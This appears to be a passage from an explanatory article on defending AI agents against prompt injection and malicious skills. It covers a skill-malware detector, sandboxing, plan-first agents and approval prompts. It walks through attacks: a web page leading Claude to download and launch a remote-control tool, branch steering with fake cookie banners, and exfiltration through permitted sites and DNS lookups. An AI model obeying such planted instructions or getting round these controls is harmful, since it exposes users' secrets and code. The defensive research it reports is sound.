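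2. In the dynamic layer, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in an isolated container for up to 300 seconds. It has orders to skip anything dangerous and to record what it skipped.
3. In the agentic layer, a group of language models reads the evidence from the other two layers, looks up known threats and gives the final verdict.

The dynamic layer also produces a score from 0 to 100. Each suspicious behaviour starts at 40, 70 or 100, depending on its severity. The detector multiplies this by a number from 0.45 to 1.15 that reflects the quality of the evidence. A vague statement by the testing agent gets the lowest multiplier, and behaviour that several independent records confirm gets the highest. Further limits keep weak evidence from scoring too high. The detector then combines the results:

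dynamic score = min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × (e₂ + e₃ + …) + B)

Here e₁ is the strongest piece of evidence and the other e's are the remaining pieces. B is a bonus of 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for agreement between independent groups of evidence.

Suppose a skill tells the agent to download and run an unknown program, and the testing agent refuses. This high-severity behaviour has a clear source in the skill, so it would score 100 × 0.85 = 85. A second, medium-severity instruction might score 70 × 0.70 = 49, a tenth of which is added to the total. With an assumed bonus of 5, the dynamic score would be 85 + 4.9 + 5 = 94.9, far above the threshold of 35.

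CARE's weighted sum limits how much any one kind of evidence can contribute, whereas here a single serious finding can decide the score. The second approach suits skills, which may contain one dangerous line among pages of harmless text.

Truong-Le and colleagues tested the detector on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they had set aside during development. They varied the evidence that the language models received:

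| Evidence | F1 | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 0.70 | 54 | 21 |
| Text and static evidence | 0.50 | 28 | 3 |
| Text and dynamic evidence | 0.85 | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 0.89 | 68 | 5 |

Dynamic evidence from running the skill helped the models most. Static evidence alone made them too reluctant to call a skill malicious, but adding it to the dynamic evidence helped them catch five more malicious skills. With everything combined, precision was 0.93 and recall was 0.85.

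Cisco's open-source skill scanner caught 73 malicious skills in its default setting, five more than the new detector, but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. With its optional language model, it caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones. The new detector had an advantage in this comparison because it used a much larger model for its final decisions and had the results of the trial runs.

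Models can misjudge the evidence. In one false alarm, the detector classified a research lookup skill as malware, with a risk score of 92. The skill included instructions to install a company's software by piping a script into a shell, which is the method the company recommends. The dynamic score was 27.5, below the threshold. In the final report, one finding labeled the command a harmless setup step, with a confidence of 100, and another labeled it remote code execution, with a confidence of 92.

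Truong-Le and colleagues say that the dynamic score isn't a calibrated probability. They also didn't test how different multipliers, limits or bonuses would change the results. Liu and colleagues did vary CARE's main weights and thresholds, and found the sharp change between 0.10 and 0.15. The skill detector may have similar undiscovered weak points. It also hasn't been tested against attackers who know how it works, and it could miss a skill that does nothing harmful for 300 seconds because it is waiting for a particular date or user.

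The survey mentioned earlier confirmed 157 of 98,380 public skills as malicious. If the detector performed on that collection as it did in the test, it would catch about 133 of them and also flag about 8,200 harmless skills. Because malicious skills are so rare, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The final layer alone took a median of 109 seconds per skill, not counting the trial run. A registry could use the detector to decide which skills a person should examine first, but if it removed everything the detector flagged, it would reject about one harmless skill in 12.

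## Limiting what can run without judging each command

CARE missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands in its main test, and any detector will miss some. Other controls limit which programs can start, what a running program can reach, or which steps an agent can take, without needing to recognise an attack. A lure can't get past them by being persuasive, but they also interfere with ordinary work.

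### Programs and shells on people's computers

With application control, Windows refuses to start any program that an administrator's policy doesn't allow. The policy can identify programs by their publisher's signature, their hash or their folder. Recorded Future recommends application control against ClickFix. In the QuickBooks attacks, an employee could still have pasted the command, and the script could still have downloaded its archive, but a strict policy would have stopped the remote-control program, NetSupport RAT, from starting. A policy that accepts every validly signed program could have let it through, because NetSupport RAT is a misused commercial product.

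Strict policies hinder anyone who needs new software. Employees have to wait for an administrator to approve each tool, and developers produce an unapproved program every time they compile their code. In IT Brew, Ensar Seker of SOCRadar suggests a milder rule that blocks programs unless they are common enough, old enough or on a trusted list. That rule would still hinder a company that writes its own tools, because a program with only ten users would not count as common.

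Application control alone leaves a gap, because PowerShell is itself an approved program. Constrained Language Mode keeps PowerShell's basic commands but blocks most of the Windows programming interfaces that scripts can otherwise call. The QuickBooks script used one of those interfaces to create the shortcut that restarted the malware at login, so the mode would probably have stopped that step. Seker says the mode can block downloads, but some of PowerShell's own download commands normally keep working in it. The mode therefore works best with application control, which can stop the downloaded program from running. It makes more work for administrators, whose maintenance scripts often use the same interfaces and need approval before they can run with full rights.

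Companies can also disable the Run dialog and its keyboard shortcut. Few office workers would miss it, though support staff use it to open system tools by name. Disabling it offers limited protection because attackers have already begun sending victims to Windows Terminal instead. On Macs, Seker advises restricting Terminal to people who need it. This protects most employees but not developers, who are the targets of fake installation pages.

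The browser setting that blocks websites' access to the clipboard does the least to stop an attacker, who can display the command on the page instead of placing it on the clipboard. The setting also disables "copy" buttons and can interfere with copying and pasting in web-based office programs.

### Machines, networks and credentials for agents

An agent that writes software needs a shell, but a company can run it in an environment that holds little worth stealing. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so a malicious program inside it normally can't touch the user's real files. A container is lighter and starts faster, but it shares the host's kernel, and a flaw in the kernel may let a malicious program escape. Either one protects only what the operator leaves outside it, so if the operator connects the user's home folder for convenience, the program can read that folder.

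Network limits work best outside the agent's machine, where a malicious program can't change them. A proxy, a server that all the machine's web traffic must pass through, can refuse every address that isn't on an approved list. Credentials need limits too, because a token that expires after an hour and can only read one code repository is much less useful to a thief than a developer's permanent password.

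An operator can also have the browser save downloads in a folder where no agent ever starts. That would have kept agents from taking the AGENTS.md file in Downloads as instructions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows with agents, which by default can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home folder. Without this limit, an agent could change the settings that restrict it or the profile file that a shell runs at startup. If the project folder holds an instruction file, a hijacked agent could still rewrite it and so change the instructions for the next session.

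### The support tool in a restricted machine

Suppose that Claude had met Rehberger's page while working under all these limits, in a virtual machine that the operator deletes after each task. The attack would then have gone as follows:

1. Opening the page. The proxy refuses Rehberger's site because it isn't on the list. An attacker could get around this by posting the same sentence on a permitted site, such as a GitHub issue, as Rehberger did with Jules.
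2. Downloading the tool. The proxy refuses an unknown file server, but not a file that the attacker has uploaded to a permitted code-sharing site.
3. Starting the tool. The virtual machine does nothing to prevent this. Linux can refuse to run programs from chosen folders, but an agent that builds and tests software has to be able to run new programs somewhere.
4. Contacting the attacker. The proxy refuses the connection to the command-and-control server, so Rehberger gets no command session.

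A program that reached the fourth step would be running without anyone to control it, but it could still do damage. In Embrace the Red, Rehberger warns that people often forget what an isolated host may hold, including secrets, API keys and source code. The program could read all of these and send them out through a permitted site, such as by posting them to a public repository. If the proxy filters web traffic but the machine can still look up any domain name, those lookups provide another channel, which the 0DIN attack used to fetch its payload.

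With short-lived credentials, a thief's access would end soon after the operator deleted the machine. Until then, a malicious program could still use a token within seconds of finding it, or keep running and take each replacement as it arrived. Changes to the source code could outlast the machine. If the program added a few lines to the project, and a developer later copied the work to a laptop and ran it, the attack would reach the laptop too.

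These limits also take effort to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A developer whose installations keep failing may allow a whole domain or turn the restrictions off. In Anthropic's data from June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, which may leave isolation as their main protection.

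### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the screen

All these controls assume that a page may take over the agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing that by separating the model that decides what to do from the model that looks at the screen. The design adapts CaMeL, which was made for agents that work with text.

The planning model receives the user's request and a list of available tools. Before the system takes any screenshots, the model writes a complete program for the task, with branches for whatever the agent might encounter. A separate perception model looks at the screen, but only to answer questions in the program. It can return the coordinates of a button, a description of the page, or whether a statement about the page is true. Ordinary software, which Foerster and colleagues call the interpreter, runs the program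 and uses those answers to choose among the branches.

In the invoice example from the start, part of the program might look like this:

1. Describe the screen.
2. Check whether a cookie banner is visible.
3. If so, find its "accept" button and click it. Otherwise, continue.
4. Find the invoice total and copy it.

The program has to cover many possible situations in advance. Plans in the main design averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

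Suppose the page tells the agent to download a support tool and launch it. The perception model may read this instruction and even be fooled by it, but it can't add a step to the program. The planning model could add one, but it never receives the page's content. In ZombAIs, Claude improvised a search for the file, a permission change and a launch. If the program doesn't already contain those steps, the page can't add them. This guarantee comes from the software's design, so it doesn't depend on either model's ability to resist manipulation.

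### What an attacker can still steer

The attacker can still make the perception model return a false answer. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the false answer sends the program down a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. When the program requested the location of the banner's button, the perception model returned the location of the fake one, and the click took the browser to the attacker's site. Almost every browsing plan includes a step for cookie banners because websites show them so often.

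The same trick could presumably turn a planned click into a click on a download link. The file would stay unopened unless the attacker could redirect enough of the remaining clicks and keystrokes to launch it. Foerster and colleagues expect attacks to get harder the more coordinated lies they require.

A request to install a VPN client is easier to exploit, because the plan must include downloading and starting a program. The attacker only has to influence which program the agent finds. A plan that copied a command from a web page and typed it into a terminal would be more dangerous still, because the attacker would be writing the command even though the steps were fixed.

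Two checks on the perception model's answers gave limited protection. One compared the answers with the page's code. It caught six of ten fake cookie banners but raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The other added a second model to inspect the screenshot. It caught five of ten attacks in a harder advertising format and raised false alarms on three of the 17 harmless tasks. Even the stronger check missed a separate attack that altered an advertisement's pixels so that the perception model chose the wrong link and gave a believable reason.

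The design doesn't work for some tasks. If a user asks an agent to follow the setup notes in a repository, the planner can't write the steps without reading the untrusted text that contains them. The design would have stopped the 0DIN attack only by preventing the agent from carrying out the developer's request as given.

### The cost in completed tasks

Foerster and colleagues report keeping "up to 57%" of a frontier model's performance on the OSWorld desktop tasks, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks within 15 steps. With it, the agent solved 31 of those 109 (28%) on the first try and 62 (57%) within five tries. A user would benefit from the extra tries only if something could recognise the successful one, and a failed try may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

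The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the design. The researchers chose the 109 tasks because the undefended agent had solved them, so its score on them is 100% by construction. That agent would probably fail some of them in a second run.

The paper's other headline figure, an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, also comes from comparing unequal numbers of attempts. UI-TARS alone solved 60 of 339 tasks (17.7%) in one try. With the plan-first design, it solved 77 (22.7%) in three tries but only 51 (15.0%) in one. The design lowered this weaker model's single-attempt success rate a little, and Claude's much more.

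The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one, or 6.57 times as many with the stronger check on the perception model. Better planning models should reduce the loss in completed tasks. In a test of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five tries, while the weakest two solved four.

Web tasks may be harder for plan-first agents. *Secure-CUA* (2026) compares three agents on 100 tasks in each of four WebArena applications, which are test copies of ordinary kinds of website. Its version of the plan-first agent completed 13.17% of tasks on average, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 53.55% for the paper's own design, which took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Researchers may put more work into their own system than into a competitor's, but a 40-point gap is too large to dismiss. It suggests that a fixed plan is currently too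 restrictive for much everyday browsing.

### Asking a person before the launch

Many products instead ask the user to approve risky steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts usually show a command rather than its effects. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports of trouble it analyses, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had turned prompts off.

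Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a better prompt should contain. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

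The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
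| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped further, but the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. The study also assumed that the summary was correct. In a separate test, the software that tracks where files come from detected 89.2% of violations, so some misleading prompts would still reach the user.

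None of the scenarios involved launching a downloaded program, but the design principles still apply. Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating the user's own request, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect and linking each claim to evidence. For Rehberger's tool, the prompt "Allow Claude to run support-tool?" would give the user almost no information. A useful prompt would show that the user asked the agent to open a page, that the page contained instructions to download a program, and that the program came from an unfamiliar site with no known publisher. It would also list the folders, accounts and networks the program could reach.

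More informative prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of a developer's day, and there is good evidence that people stop reading well before that. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from the company's experiment with a planted dangerous command, which testers blocked about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

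Anthropic used this study to justify replacing prompts with its own classifier. The testers also weren't protecting their own computers or code, so people with more at stake might do better. Hossain's volunteers refused far more unsafe requests, 45% even with the shortest prompt, but judging requests was their only job, and half of the requests were unsafe. An office worker or developer who sees one malicious request among thousands is much more like Anthropic's testers than Hossain's volunteers.

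Careful people also approve actions without checking them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, and heavier users may hear about more incidents, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people is enough.

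Watching the agent work only partly replaces a good prompt. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. The screen can also change between the check and the action, so an approved click may land on something nobody reviewed.

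Fewer, better-timed prompts would probably help. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes logging low-risk navigation and reserving previews and confirmations for high-impact actions. The operator could let the agent download a program without asking, then show the user a single, detailed prompt before the first launch. Separate prompts for the download, the permission change and the launch would each look routine, and by the third the user might be approving out of habit.
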